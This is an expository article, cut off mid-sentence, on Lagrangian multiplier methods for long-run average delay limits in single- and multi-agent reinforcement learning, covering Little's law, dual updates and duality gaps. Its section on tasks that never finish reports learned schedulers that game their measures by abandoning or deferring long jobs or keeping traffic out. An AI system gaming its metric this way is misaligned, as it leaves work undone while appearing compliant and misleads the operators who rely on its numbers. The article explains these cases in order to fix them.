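# Lagrangian methods for long-run delay constraints in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the gap between per-agent and system-wide guarantees

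## What does a long-run delay constraint ask of several agents at once?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in a changing environment. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps what the agent observes to an action, and the agent learns by changing its policy to earn more reward. In many engineering problems, maximizing reward is not enough. A phone, for example, should finish its computing tasks on little energy without keeping them waiting too long. A long-run delay constraint requires the average delay, over an indefinitely long run, to be at most a number D. Meeting it is harder when several agents learn at the same time and share the equipment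 whose congestion causes the delay.

Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks*, describe a typical case. At each time step, every mobile device in an area runs a task itself, sends it wirelessly to a shared server nearby, or postpones it. A device's state may include its task backlog, its battery level and the time since it last processed any data. Offloading looks attractive for each device, but the channel and the server have limited capacity, so when too many devices offload at once, they all perform worse. Fox and colleagues limit how often each device may offload over the long run, but not delay. Suppose the operator of the same system instead requires that tasks take at most 20 milliseconds on average.

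### One device with a limit

The standard model for a single such device is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP: a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise and long-run costs that must stay below set limits. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as an ordinary decision process plus a "constraint tuple", which holds among other things a cost function and a threshold. For the device, let $r(s,a)$ be minus the energy it spends when it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Let $c(s,a)$ be the delay cost of that step, scaled so that its long-run average equals the mean delay of a task. The problem is then

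$$\text{maximise } \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le D .$$

The constraint uses a $\limsup$ because a running average may never converge. The $\limsup$ is the highest level to which the average keeps returning. Goyal, Kumar and Sharma (2008) define their averages this way in *Optimal Cross Layer Scheduling of Transmissions over a Fading Multiaccess Channel*. Others assume that the limit exists and write a plain $\lim$, as Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) do for a bound on the summed resource use of many agents in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*. Lagrangian methods solve such problems by penalizing each unit of delay above the bound by an amount called the multiplier.

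### What an average permits

Ten tasks with delays of 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 48, 48 and 48 milliseconds have a mean of 20, so they meet a 20-millisecond limit exactly, although three tasks in a row took more than twice that long. The long-run average stays at 20 if the pattern repeats. It also stays at 20 if the pattern stretches, with seven good tasks and three bad ones followed by fourteen and six, then twenty-one and nine. Every block still averages 20, and each new block's share of the whole run shrinks toward zero, so the average converges even though the bad stretches grow without bound. Very long delays in the first month don't affect the long-run average either, because their total is fixed and is divided by $T$, which goes to infinity.

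Amaya-Corredor and colleagues separate this average-constrained setting from "safe" reinforcement learning, by which they mean limits that must hold at every step. They recommend the average constraint for resource management, where momentary spikes do little harm. That is reasonable for brief spikes, but an average constraint does not require spikes to be brief.

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ allows a second kind of slack because it averages over runs. Suppose a device starts, with equal chance, in one of two modes that it can never leave, with mean delays of 5 and 35 milliseconds. Its expected average delay is 20 milliseconds, but every run averages either 5 or 35, and half of all runs break the limit permanently. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) points out that when a process can get trapped like this and the limits are on expectations, the only optimal policy may violate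 Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any state the plan has reached. Placing the limits on each run avoids this problem.

Much of the literature replaces the long-run average with a discounted sum, in which the cost at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ below one. Wachi and colleagues list this among the most popular formulations and note that many well-known algorithms are based on it. Multiplying the sum by $1-\gamma$ puts it on the same scale as an average. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one task per step, the repeated ten-task pattern scores 19.6 and meets the limit. If the three slow tasks come first in each block, the score rises to 20.4 and exceeds the limit, though the long-run average is unchanged. The discrepancy is larger for a device that delays its tasks by 10 milliseconds for the first hundred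 steps and by 50 from then on. It scores about 25, half its long-run average.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues that, in tasks that never end, discounting favours the short term and gives solutions that depend on where the process starts. Pushing the discount factor $\gamma$ towards one reduces the distortion but makes learning slow and unstable. Still, discounting can legitimately be used to solve average problems. Goyal and colleagues prove, for the priced version of their scheduling problem, that the best average-cost policy is a limit of the best discounted policies as $\gamma$ approaches one, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses rescaled discounted values to build an algorithm for average constraints. Practice has lagged behind this theory, and *Multi-Objective Reward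 and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents its ACPO algorithm as the first practical method to combine deep neural networks with average constraints. Readers should therefore check whether a "long-term" guarantee in this field covers a discounted sum or a long-run average.

A per-task deadline is much stricter than an average limit. It requires every task to finish within, for example, 20 milliseconds with probability one, and the ten-task run fails it at the eighth task. A percentile limit allows a set share of exceptions, such as at most 5% of tasks over 40 milliseconds. The same run fails this limit too, because 30% of its tasks take longer than that. An average limit implies a weak percentile limit. Delays are never negative, so if their mean is at most $D$, the share of tasks that take $x$ or longer is at most $D/x$ (Markov's inequality). A mean of 20 milliseconds therefore allows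 up to a fifth of all tasks to take 100 milliseconds. A percentile limit does not imply any average limit, because the slowest 5% of tasks can take arbitrarily long.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, for a robot that must stay within safe states, a limit on expected cumulative cost can, with a suitable cost, imply a limit on the probability of leaving those states, but the two limits are not equivalent. The usual argument for the implication, which Wachi and colleagues spell out, is that the probability of at least one bad event cannot exceed the expected number of bad events. Delay can be handled more simply by assigning a cost of 1 to each late task and 0 to each punctual one, so that the average cost per task is the share of late tasks. A percentile limit on task delay then becomes another long-run average limit with a different cost function,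 provided that the state records how long each task has already waited.

### From delay to backlog

A learning agent receives its reward step by step, but a task's delay becomes known only when the task finishes. Queueing theory supplies a way round this. By Little's law, the mean number of tasks in a system, $L$, equals the arrival rate, $\alpha$, times the mean time a task spends there, $W$:

$$L=\alpha W .$$

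Little (2011) gives a short proof of Little's law in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*. As an example, suppose 500 tasks arrive at a device over 10 seconds, with the queue empty at the start and end, and the area under a plot of the number of tasks present over time is 10 task-seconds. Dividing that area by 10 seconds gives an average of one task present. Dividing it by 500 tasks gives an average of 0.02 seconds in the system per task. The arrival rate of 50 tasks a second, multiplied by the average time of 0.02 seconds, equals the average of one task present. The law holds because each moment a task spends in the queue adds to both the count and that task's waiting time.

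The proof doesn't assume steady arrivals or a particular order of service. It also applies to each class of items separately, so it covers one device's tasks even when they share a queue with other devices' tasks. For the device with 50 tasks a second, a delay limit of 20 milliseconds is equivalent to a mean backlog limit of one task, and the device can observe its backlog at every step. Goyal and colleagues make this substitution to turn a packet-delay problem into a queue-length problem.

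The backlog limit can replace the delay limit only while the arrival rate stays fixed. If the device may refuse tasks and admits 25 a second instead of 50, a mean backlog of one task means a mean delay of 40 milliseconds instead of 20. The law also applies only to means. With tasks of equal length, serving the newest first instead of the oldest doesn't change the backlog at any instant, so the mean delay stays the same, but a few tasks can wait far longer.

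### Origins in communication networks

Network engineers worked on delay limits of this kind well before deep reinforcement learning. In *Optimal flow control of a class of queueing networks in equilibrium*, Lazar (1983) studied how to maximize traffic through a computer network while keeping average delay bounded. The optimal control is a window, meaning that the sender transmits freely until a fixed number of packets await acknowledgement, then stops. The window's size depends partly on the delay bound. *Optimality Results for a Simple Flow Control Problem* (1987) limits the average queue instead, formulates the problem as a constrained Markov decision process and solves it with Lagrangian arguments. The optimal policy is again a threshold, and it keeps the average queue exactly at the limit.

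In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) gave a unified treatment of problems in which a single controller minimises one cost while keeping others, such as delay or the probability of losing a packet, below their limits. For wireless networks, where delay trades off against power, Berry and Gallager (2002) worked out in *Communication over fading channels with delay constraints* how much average transmission power a sender needs for a given average delay over a channel of varying quality. Goyal and colleagues extended the problem to many senders. Even with a central controller at the receiver that knows every queue and every channel, they found the exact problem computationally intractable and used an approximation.

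### Several agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning replaces the single controller with several learners. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) classifies the methods by what information is available to whom during training and execution. Under full centralisation, one program picks all the actions, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of devices. With three choices per device, ten devices have 59,049 joint actions and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Under full decentralisation, each agent learns and acts alone. Centralised training with decentralised execution lies between the two. Training, often in a simulator, may use any information, including the other agents' policies and the true state of the whole system, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations.

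*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to cooperative problems. In a common version, a central "critic" network estimates the value of joint actions and guides the learning of all the separate policies. Engineers discard the critic before deployment. During training, a central program can add up every device's delay and compare the total with the limit, but in operation no device has access to the total unless someone builds a separate channel for it.

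Agents that act separately also randomise separately. Their joint behaviour is a product policy, in which each agent draws its action independently of the others, given the state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a_i\mid s).$$

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let every agent observe the full state $s$. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues let each agent observe only its own part of the state, which is closer to what a phone can observe. In both settings the agents choose their actions independently, which rules out some useful joint behaviour. Suppose two devices share a server that can handle one task at a time, and each should offload half the time. A shared coin flip could decide which device offloads at each step, so they would never collide. If each device flips its own coin instead, and the state never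 changes, they collide in a quarter of all steps and leave the server idle in another quarter.

### Two guarantees

When all agents follow the joint policy $\pi$, agent $i$'s tasks have a long-run average delay of $W_i(\pi)$. A per-agent guarantee means that one agent's long-run average meets its own limit, $W_i(\pi)\le D_i$. A system-wide guarantee means that a quantity computed over all agents, such as the mean delay across all tasks in the network, meets its limit when all the agents act together.

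The distinction between system-wide and per-agent delay constraints predates the learning methods. In *Decentralized Network Flow Control*, Bovopoulos and Lazar (1989) maximised a network's throughput first under one bound on the expected delay of all packets, and then under a separate bound for each user's packets. Hsiao and Lazar (1990) made a similar distinction between a network criterion and a user criterion in *Optimal flow control of multiclass queueing networks with partial information*. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes a similar choice in commercial networks. On the Internet, quality fell for everyone as users joined, whereas ATM, a rival design, could agree to bounds on delay and losses for a single session, which in return had to keep its traffic within agreed limits.

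A system-wide mean delay can hide a badly served agent. If two devices carry equal traffic with mean delays of 10 and 30 milliseconds, the overall mean is 20, but the second device's users still wait 30 on average. Per-agent limits can also allow a long total delay. If each device may hold a task for up to 20 milliseconds, a task that passes through three devices can take 60.

Congestion causes a subtler problem, because $W_i$ depends on the whole joint policy $\pi$, not only on agent $i$'s part of it. Suppose the shared server can finish 100 tasks a second, and arrivals and service times follow M/M/1, the simplest random model in queueing theory. Mean delay is then one second divided by the spare capacity in tasks per second. A device that sends 9 tasks a second to an otherwise idle server sees a mean delay of 1/91 of a second, or 11 milliseconds, well within its limit. With ten such devices,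 the spare capacity falls to 10 and everyone's mean delay rises to 100 milliseconds, even though no device has changed its policy. A per-agent guarantee based on testing one device alone is therefore of little use unless it also fixes what the other devices do.

Agents may know the collective limit without knowing what each must do to meet it. If a hundred devices must together keep some total below a cap, a device that sees only its own queue cannot tell whether it is using too much or giving up more than it needs to. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues observed the effect of this problem in a simulated electricity grid, where the cap was on total load rather than delay. Without communication, their agents stayed under the cap only by postponing their demand indefinitely.

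## How does a multiplier turn a long-run average into a reward at every step?

A long-run delay limit applies to the average delay over many steps, so no single step can meet or break it. A Lagrangian method therefore has to turn the limit into a penalty at each step. An example with one device and two possible actions shows how this works.

Suppose the device can serve each task fast or slowly. Fast service uses 3 units of energy and takes 1 time slot, while slow service uses 1 unit and takes 5 slots. Tasks don't delay each other, and average delay may be at most $D=2$ slots. If the device serves a share $p$ of its tasks fast, its average delay is $5-4p$ slots and its average energy use is $1+2p$ units per task. The limit therefore requires $p\ge 0.75$, and since energy use rises with $p$, the best mix is 75% fast, at 2.5 units per task. Serving every task slowly would break the limit, while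 serving every task fast would reduce the average delay to 1 slot but use 3 units per task.

### From a limit to a price

Let $R(\pi)$ be the long-run average reward of policy $\pi$ and $W(\pi)$ its average delay, and assume that both limits exist. The Lagrangian subtracts from the reward the delay above the limit, priced at the multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(W(\pi)-D\big).$$

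Both terms are averages over the same steps, so they combine into one:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,(c(s_t,a_t)-D)\big)\Big].$$

The expression inside the sum is a reward that the agent can receive at every step. While $\lambda$ stays fixed, no constraint remains, so any standard learning algorithm can look for the best policy. $\lambda D$ is the same at every step whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) leaves it out and trains on $r-\lambda c$.

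For the device, a step is one task. At price $\lambda$, a fast task costs $3+\lambda(1-2)=3-\lambda$ and a slow one costs $1+\lambda(5-2)=1+3\lambda$. The two tie at $\lambda=0.5$, where each costs 2.5, the same as the energy of the best mix. Below this critical price the device should always choose slow service, and above it always fast. At exactly 0.5 every mix has the same cost, so the 75% mix is optimal, but so is every other mix.

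*Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (Wang, Esgin and Goudarzi, 2026) uses the same construction for cars that send computing tasks to roadside servers. It constrains reliability rather than delay, requiring at least a share $\theta$ of tasks to succeed over the long run. Each failed task has a constraint cost of $\theta$ and each successful one a cost of $\theta-1$. This cost is multiplied by $\lambda$ and subtracted from the reward, so a failure lowers the car's reward by $\lambda\theta$ and a success raises it by $\lambda(1-\theta)$. The gap between the two outcomes is $\lambda$ whatever the value of $\theta$, so the threshold influences the cars' choices only through $\lambda$. In tests with real computing workloads, about 96% of tasks succeeded, close to the threshold.

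### Finding the price

In practice nobody knows the critical price in advance. The search for it starts from the dual function, the best value of the priced problem at each price:

$$d(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

A policy that meets the limit has $W(\pi)-D\le 0$, so the multiplier term never lowers its score. Therefore $d(\lambda)$ is at least the best reward any policy can earn while meeting the limit, and the minimum of $d$ is the tightest of these upper bounds. For the device, whose reward is minus its energy, $d$ falls from $-1$ at $\lambda=0$ to $-2.5$ at $\lambda=0.5$ and then rises.

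For any one policy, $L$ is a straight line in $\lambda$ with slope $D-W(\pi)$. The dual function is the upper edge of all these lines, so it is convex, and its slope at a given price is $D$ minus the delay of the best policy at that price. Moving downhill on $d$ therefore means raising the price when delay is too long and lowering it when there is slack:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(W(\pi_k)-D)\}.$$

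Here $\eta$ is a step size. The formula needs no term for how the best policy changes with the multiplier, because small changes to a policy that is already best have no first-order effect on $L$. Economists call this the envelope theorem. *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) uses it to analyse a learning algorithm of this kind, in which an actor improves the policy while a critic estimates its value.

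Taking the maximum with zero keeps the multiplier from turning negative. If the device's limit were 6 slots, even slow service would keep the delay below the limit at every update. Without the maximum, the multiplier would drop below zero and the device would earn a reward for delaying its tasks.

The whole procedure is a loop inside a loop:

```
start with any policy π and price λ = 0
repeat:
    repeat many times:
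        in state s, take action a; receive reward r and delay cost c
        shaped reward = r − λ (c − D)
        improve π by ordinary reinforcement learning on the shaped reward
    estimate W, the average delay under π
    λ = max(0, λ + η (W − D))
```

With $\eta=0.08$ and perfect learning in the inner loop, the device's multiplier rises from 0 to 0.24, 0.48 and 0.72. The device then switches to fast service, its delay drops to 1 slot, and the multiplier falls by 0.08 per update. The multiplier then oscillates around the critical value without converging.

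An engineer could instead guess a multiplier and keep it fixed. Tessler and colleagues compared the two approaches on six simulated robots, limiting average motor torque, rather than delay, to 25% of a fixed scale. A fixed multiplier of 0.1 left HalfCheetah at about 14% torque with a reward of roughly zero, and Humanoid at 28.5%, above the limit. Learned multipliers brought HalfCheetah to 26.7% with a reward of 1,547, and Humanoid to 24.3% with a reward of 606. Learning the multiplier spared the engineers a separate search for each robot, but three of the six robots still finished slightly above 25%.

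### Why the price must move slowly

The update goes downhill on $d$ only if $W(\pi_k)$ is the delay of the best policy for the current multiplier. After the multiplier changes, the agent takes time to relearn and its queue takes time to drain. Suppose the device updates its multiplier after every task, with $\eta=0.08$, but takes 1,000 tasks to learn to switch from slow to fast service. Its delay meanwhile stays 3 slots over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 0.24 per task and reaches 240, almost 500 times its proper value. After the switch, the multiplier falls by only 0.08 per task, so the device uses faster service than the limit requires for about 3,000 tasks.

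One remedy is to train the policy fully at each value of the multiplier. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) bounds the number of multiplier updates this method needs. The bound grows with the squared distance between the starting multiplier and the best one. A larger step size reduces the bound but increases the final error, and any shortfall in training the policy adds to that error. Full training at every multiplier value often takes too much computation, so many algorithms update the policy and the multiplier together, at different speeds.

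Tessler and colleagues state the usual condition. If $\beta_k$ is the policy's step size at update $k$ and $\eta_k$ the price's, then

$$\sum_k\beta_k=\sum_k\eta_k=\infty,\qquad \sum_k(\beta_k^2+\eta_k^2)<\infty,\qquad \frac{\eta_k}{\beta_k}\to 0 .$$

The step sizes have infinite sums, so the policy and the multiplier can move as far as they need to, and the finite sums of their squares make the noise die out. The two timescales separate because the ratio $\eta_k/\beta_k$ goes to zero. For example, $\beta_k=k^{-0.6}$ and $\eta_k=1/k$ satisfy all the conditions, and after a million updates the policy's step size is about 250 times the multiplier's. The multiplier changes so slowly that the policy adapts to it before it has moved noticeably. Borkar's analysis uses the same idea under the name multiscale stochastic approximation.

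Tessler and colleagues prove that under such conditions their algorithm converges to a policy that meets the limit. The proof assumes that any policy whose penalty can't be reduced by a small change meets the limit. Even then, the resulting policy may be only locally optimal. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012), in *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar local result in which both the objective and the constraints are true long-run averages. In their experiment, which is also closer to a delay limit, the algorithm converged to a policy that routed work through a multi-stage queueing network while keeping average queue lengths bounded.

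Fox and colleagues point out that because the multiplier stays fixed while the policy trains, the inner loop can use any standard algorithm that suits the problem, from table-based learning to deep networks. They also add an even slower outer loop that changes the constraint limits.

### Charging for delay before a task finishes

The two-action device could penalize delay immediately because each kind of service had a known duration. In a real queue, the duration depends on what happens later. For its experiments on dispatching rules in data centres, *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (Jia, Johari and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the duration when a task arrives by adding one to the number of tasks already at the server and dividing the result by the server's service rate. This estimate is sensible if the server takes tasks in order of arrival and its speed is known.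 It fails for an agent that can reorder tasks or change the speed of service, as many learning agents can.

Little's law gives a charge that needs no forecast. Neely and Supittayapornpong (2009), in *Stochastic Optimization for Markov Modulated Networks*, derive it for packets on a wireless link. Let $q_t$ be the backlog in slot $t$, that is, the number of tasks present, and $n_t$ the number of new tasks the device accepts in that slot. The cost for the slot is

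$$g_t=q_t-D\,n_t,$$

and the constraint is that the long-run average of $g_t$ must be at most zero. If the device accepts $\alpha$ tasks per slot on average, this means that mean backlog is at most $\alpha D$. By Little's law mean backlog is also $\alpha W$, so $W\le D$ whenever $\alpha$ is positive. The shaped reward becomes

$$r_t-\lambda\,(q_t-D\,n_t).$$

This works because the per-slot amounts for each finished task add up to its delay minus the limit. The task brings a credit of $D$ when it is accepted, then adds 1 to the backlog in each slot it spends in the system. Under a 2-slot limit, a task that takes 5 slots adds a total of $5-2=3$, and one that takes 1 slot adds $1-2=-1$. The device priced these same amounts in the two-action example, and the critical price is again 0.5.

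The credit for accepted tasks also keeps the limit correct when the device refuses some tasks, unlike a fixed backlog limit. If a device with a 20-millisecond delay limit admits 25 tasks a second instead of 50, the allowed mean backlog falls from $50\times 0.02=1$ task to $25\times 0.02=0.5$, so a mean backlog of one task now breaks the constraint.

A device can still meet the constraint by refusing every task, since it then has no backlog, earns no credit and has an average cost of zero. The reward therefore has to penalise refusal. Neely and Supittayapornpong do this by minimising the rate at which the system drops packets.

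### Tasks that never finish

If the penalty for a task's delay is applied only when the task finishes, a device can appear to meet the limit by abandoning long tasks. Suppose that, of every 100 tasks, 90 take 1 slot and 10 take 11 slots, and the limit on mean delay is 1.5. A device that finishes everything has a mean delay of 2 and breaks the limit. A device that finishes only the short tasks has a mean delay of 1 among completed tasks, so it appears to comply while 10 of every 100 tasks wait forever. The penalty makes the problem worse by giving the agent a reason to find this policy, since finishing a long task adds a penalty of $\lambda(11-1.5)=9.5\lambda$ and abandoning it in the queue adds none. With the backlog penalty, each abandoned task adds $\lambda$ in every slot from then on, and the average penalty grows without bound.

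Even a backlog penalty can fail if the training run has a known end. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) presents Decima, a learned scheduler for computing clusters. Its reward after each action was minus the time since the previous action multiplied by the number of jobs present, so that, by Little's law, maximising reward would minimise average completion time. When training runs ended at a predictable moment, an agent could learn to defer some large jobs until then, because unfinished jobs carried no penalty once the run ended. In operation, where jobs keep arriving indefinitely, some large jobs never ran. The developers solved this by drawing the length of each training run from an exponential distribution, so the time already elapsed gave no information about the time remaining.

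Evaluation has the same weakness. In traffic-signal control, where the delay is travel time, *A Parallel Hybrid Action Space Reinforcement Learning Model* (2025) found that clearing the remaining traffic at the end of a simulation made average travel times look too short. It instead reports the average travel time for vehicles that reached their destinations and the share of vehicles that did so within an hour. The share is essential because the average covers only completed trips.

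A controller can also shorten measured travel times by keeping cars out of the network. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) therefore uses time from each vehicle's scheduled departure as its main measure, and counts a vehicle that never enters as waiting until the evaluation window ends. This still favours controllers that leave demand unserved, because unfinished trips are cut off at the end of the window. The effect was small in that study, where leaving out vehicles scheduled near the end widened the differences between controllers by at most 7% and reversed none of them. It may be larger for an agent in training, which can learn to exploit the cut-off.

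### Why pricing loses nothing for one agent

For the two-action device, the lowest value of the dual function equals the best reward under the constraint, so the difference between them, called the duality gap, is zero. A zero gap is less obvious for a device with many states, because average delay can be a non-convex function of the action probabilities. A small change to the probabilities in one state changes how often the device visits the others.

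The difficulty disappears when one describes a policy by its occupation measure, $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, the long-run share of time that the process spends in state $s$ with action $a$. Average reward and average delay are then both weighted sums:

$$R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad W(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Both are linear in $\rho$. The possible measures also form a simple set. Their entries are nonnegative and sum to one, and the process must enter each state as often as it occupies it:

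$$\sum_{a}\rho(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s',$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. In a finite system where no policy can trap the process in one of several separate regions, every solution of these equations belongs to some policy. The agent recovers that policy by dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total share of time in state $s$. States that the process never visits in the long run can have any action.

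All these conditions are linear, so the set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two occupation measures is also an occupation measure. If one policy has a delay of 1 and an energy of 3, and another has a delay of 5 and an energy of 1, then for each point on the line between them, there is a policy that achieves it. Such a policy is generally not the state-by-state average of the two, because they may visit the states at different rates.

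Let $P(D)$ be the best reward under delay limit $D$. Mixing the occupation measures of the best policies for two limits equally gives a policy that meets the limit halfway between them and earns the average of their rewards. The best reward at the middle limit is at least that high, so $P$ is concave, meaning that its graph never falls below a straight line between two of its points. Some straight line therefore touches the graph at $D$ and never falls below it. With that line's slope as the multiplier, no policy's penalized reward can exceed $P(D)$, so the duality gap is zero.

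Paternain and colleagues prove this for discounted sums with continuous states and actions, provided that rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman reaches the same conclusion for costs summed over a whole run. He writes the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version as two linear programs and shows that, under suitable conditions, they have the same optimal value.

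Slater's condition requires that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. The room limits how high the price can go. If a policy $\hat\pi$ has a delay of at most $D-\zeta$, for a margin $\zeta>0$, then pricing raises its score by at least $\lambda\zeta$. At the best price $\lambda^*$ no policy scores above $P(D)$, so

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{P(D)-R(\hat\pi)}{\zeta}.$$

For the device, always choosing fast service leaves a margin of 1 slot and gives a reward of $-3$. The bound is $(-2.5+3)/1=0.5$, which equals the critical price. If the limit were 1 slot, only always-fast service would meet it, and no policy would have a margin. The gap would still be zero in this example, but every price from 0.5 upwards would be optimal, with no upper bound. If the limit were 0.9 slots, no policy would meet it, and the price would rise forever. A price that keeps rising after the policy has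 stopped changing is therefore a warning that the limit may be impossible to meet.

The margin $\zeta$ also matters when learning from data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* gives an algorithm for the case where the learned policy must satisfy the constraint exactly. It caps the multiplier at $8/\zeta$ and aims for a slightly tighter limit than the real one to leave room for estimation error. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs grows as $1/\zeta^2$, so halving the margin quadruples the data. If a small violation is acceptable, this dependence on the margin disappears.

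The same work notes that with one constraint, an optimal solution needs to combine at most two deterministic policies. Its algorithm returns a mixture from which the agent draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. For the two-action device, this could mean a 75% chance of always choosing fast service. The expected delay would be 2 slots, but a quarter of runs would have a delay of 5. If the agent instead drew again for each task, the expected delay would be the same, but every run would average 2 slots in the long run.

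### What the price measures

The slope of $P(D)$ shows how much energy the device saves for each extra slot of allowed delay. For limits between 1 and 5 slots, its lowest average energy is $3.5-D/2$. Relaxing the limit from 2 slots to 3 therefore lowers it from 2.5 units to 2, and this saving of 0.5 units is the critical value of the multiplier. From 5 slots upwards, slow service alone is enough, so allowing more delay saves no energy and the multiplier is zero.

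Real trade-off curves usually have several segments. In *Delay-Optimal Probabilistic Scheduling with Arbitrary Arrival and Adaptive Transmission*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied a transmitter that uses more power to send faster. They limited average power and minimised delay, the reverse of the device's problem, and found a decreasing, convex curve made of straight segments. Within a segment, a single multiplier value applies, and the optimum mixes the policies at the segment's two ends. At a corner, a range of multiplier values leads to the same policy, so small errors in the multiplier don't change the policy. When delay is the constrained quantity, the multiplier is the steepness of the curve, measured in power per unit of delay.

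The best price and the best policy also satisfy a rule known as complementary slackness:

$$\lambda^*\,(W(\pi^*)-D)=0 .$$

If the duality gap is zero, then under the best constrained policy $\pi^*$, either delay is exactly at the limit or the multiplier $\lambda^*$ is zero. The Lagrangian value of $\pi^*$ at $\lambda^*$ can't exceed $d(\lambda^*)$, which equals the policy's own reward $R(\pi^*)$ when the gap is zero. If $\lambda^*$ were positive and delay were below the limit, the multiplier term would raise the Lagrangian value above $R(\pi^*)$, which is impossible.

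Engineers can use this to check a finished training run. In the experiments of Tessler and colleagues, two runs with a learned multiplier did not reach the solution that the theory describes. The Walker2d robot met the 25% torque limit without a penalty, at 24.6% and with a reward of 3,364, so its multiplier should have been zero. With a learned multiplier, it ended at 25.2% torque and a reward of only 592. The Ant robot needed a penalty, since it used 36.7% without one, but its learned multiplier brought torque down to 15.2%, so it had apparently given up more reward than the limit required.

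Some algorithms modify the dual function, which changes the rule. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) adds a small penalty on high prices, with strength $\mu$, to help the policy itself converge. When the price is positive, the resulting policy exceeds the limit by exactly $\mu\lambda$. For the device, with $\mu=0.01$ and a price of 0.5, the excess delay is 0.005 slots. An operator who needs strict compliance would have to set the limit slightly lower.

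### When the policy class is restricted

Zero gap depends on the agent being able to carry out any policy, including random ones. Suppose the device's controller is a neural network that always outputs one definite action, so it can serve all tasks fast or all tasks slowly but can't mix the two. Its best choice that meets the delay limit uses 3 units of energy, while the optimal value of the dual problem is still 2.5. The gap is 0.5, and no multiplier leads the controller to an average delay of 2 slots. A network that outputs probabilities for the two actions would close the gap. Having several agents randomise independently also restricts their joint policy in this way.

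Paternain and colleagues bound the loss for networks that can come close to every policy. Suppose that in each state the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of $\epsilon$. If $B_r$ and $B_c$ are the largest possible sizes of the reward and the delay cost in a step, then, on the scale of a per-step average, the best value of the priced problem falls by at most

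$$(B_r+\lambda_\epsilon B_c)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. A richer network reduces the loss because its $\epsilon$ is smaller. The loss grows when the limit is hard to meet, because $\lambda_\epsilon$ is then large and magnifies the error.

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ makes the bound weak for long-run problems. It arises because slightly wrong actions lead to slightly wrong states, and the errors build up. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound allows the network's occupation measure to differ from the intended one by a total of 1, where the largest possible difference is 2. As $\gamma$ approaches one, and the discounted sum approaches the long-run average, the bound exceeds 2 and guarantees nothing. This is the worst case, and the error should be much smaller for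 a queue that empties often, because old mistakes soon stop mattering. Paternain and colleagues also concede that common networks, which output only the mean and sometimes the variance of a distribution, generally can't approximate every policy.

Their experiment shows the two sources of error separately. An agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges, avoiding the unsafe one with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path method solved the penalised problem for each multiplier value, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single learning step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly, though the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. The researchers then made the agent treat groups of neighbouring squares as one state. Coarser groups produced a larger gap, and with the coarsest the agent could not learn a successful route.

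## When do local delay limits add up to a system-wide one?

Pricing can bring one agent's average delay down to its limit, but an operator usually has to promise something about the whole system. As before, $W_i(\pi)$ is agent $i$'s mean delay under the joint policy $\pi$, and $D_i$ is its limit. Let $M(\pi)$ be the delay measure that the operator cares about, and suppose that

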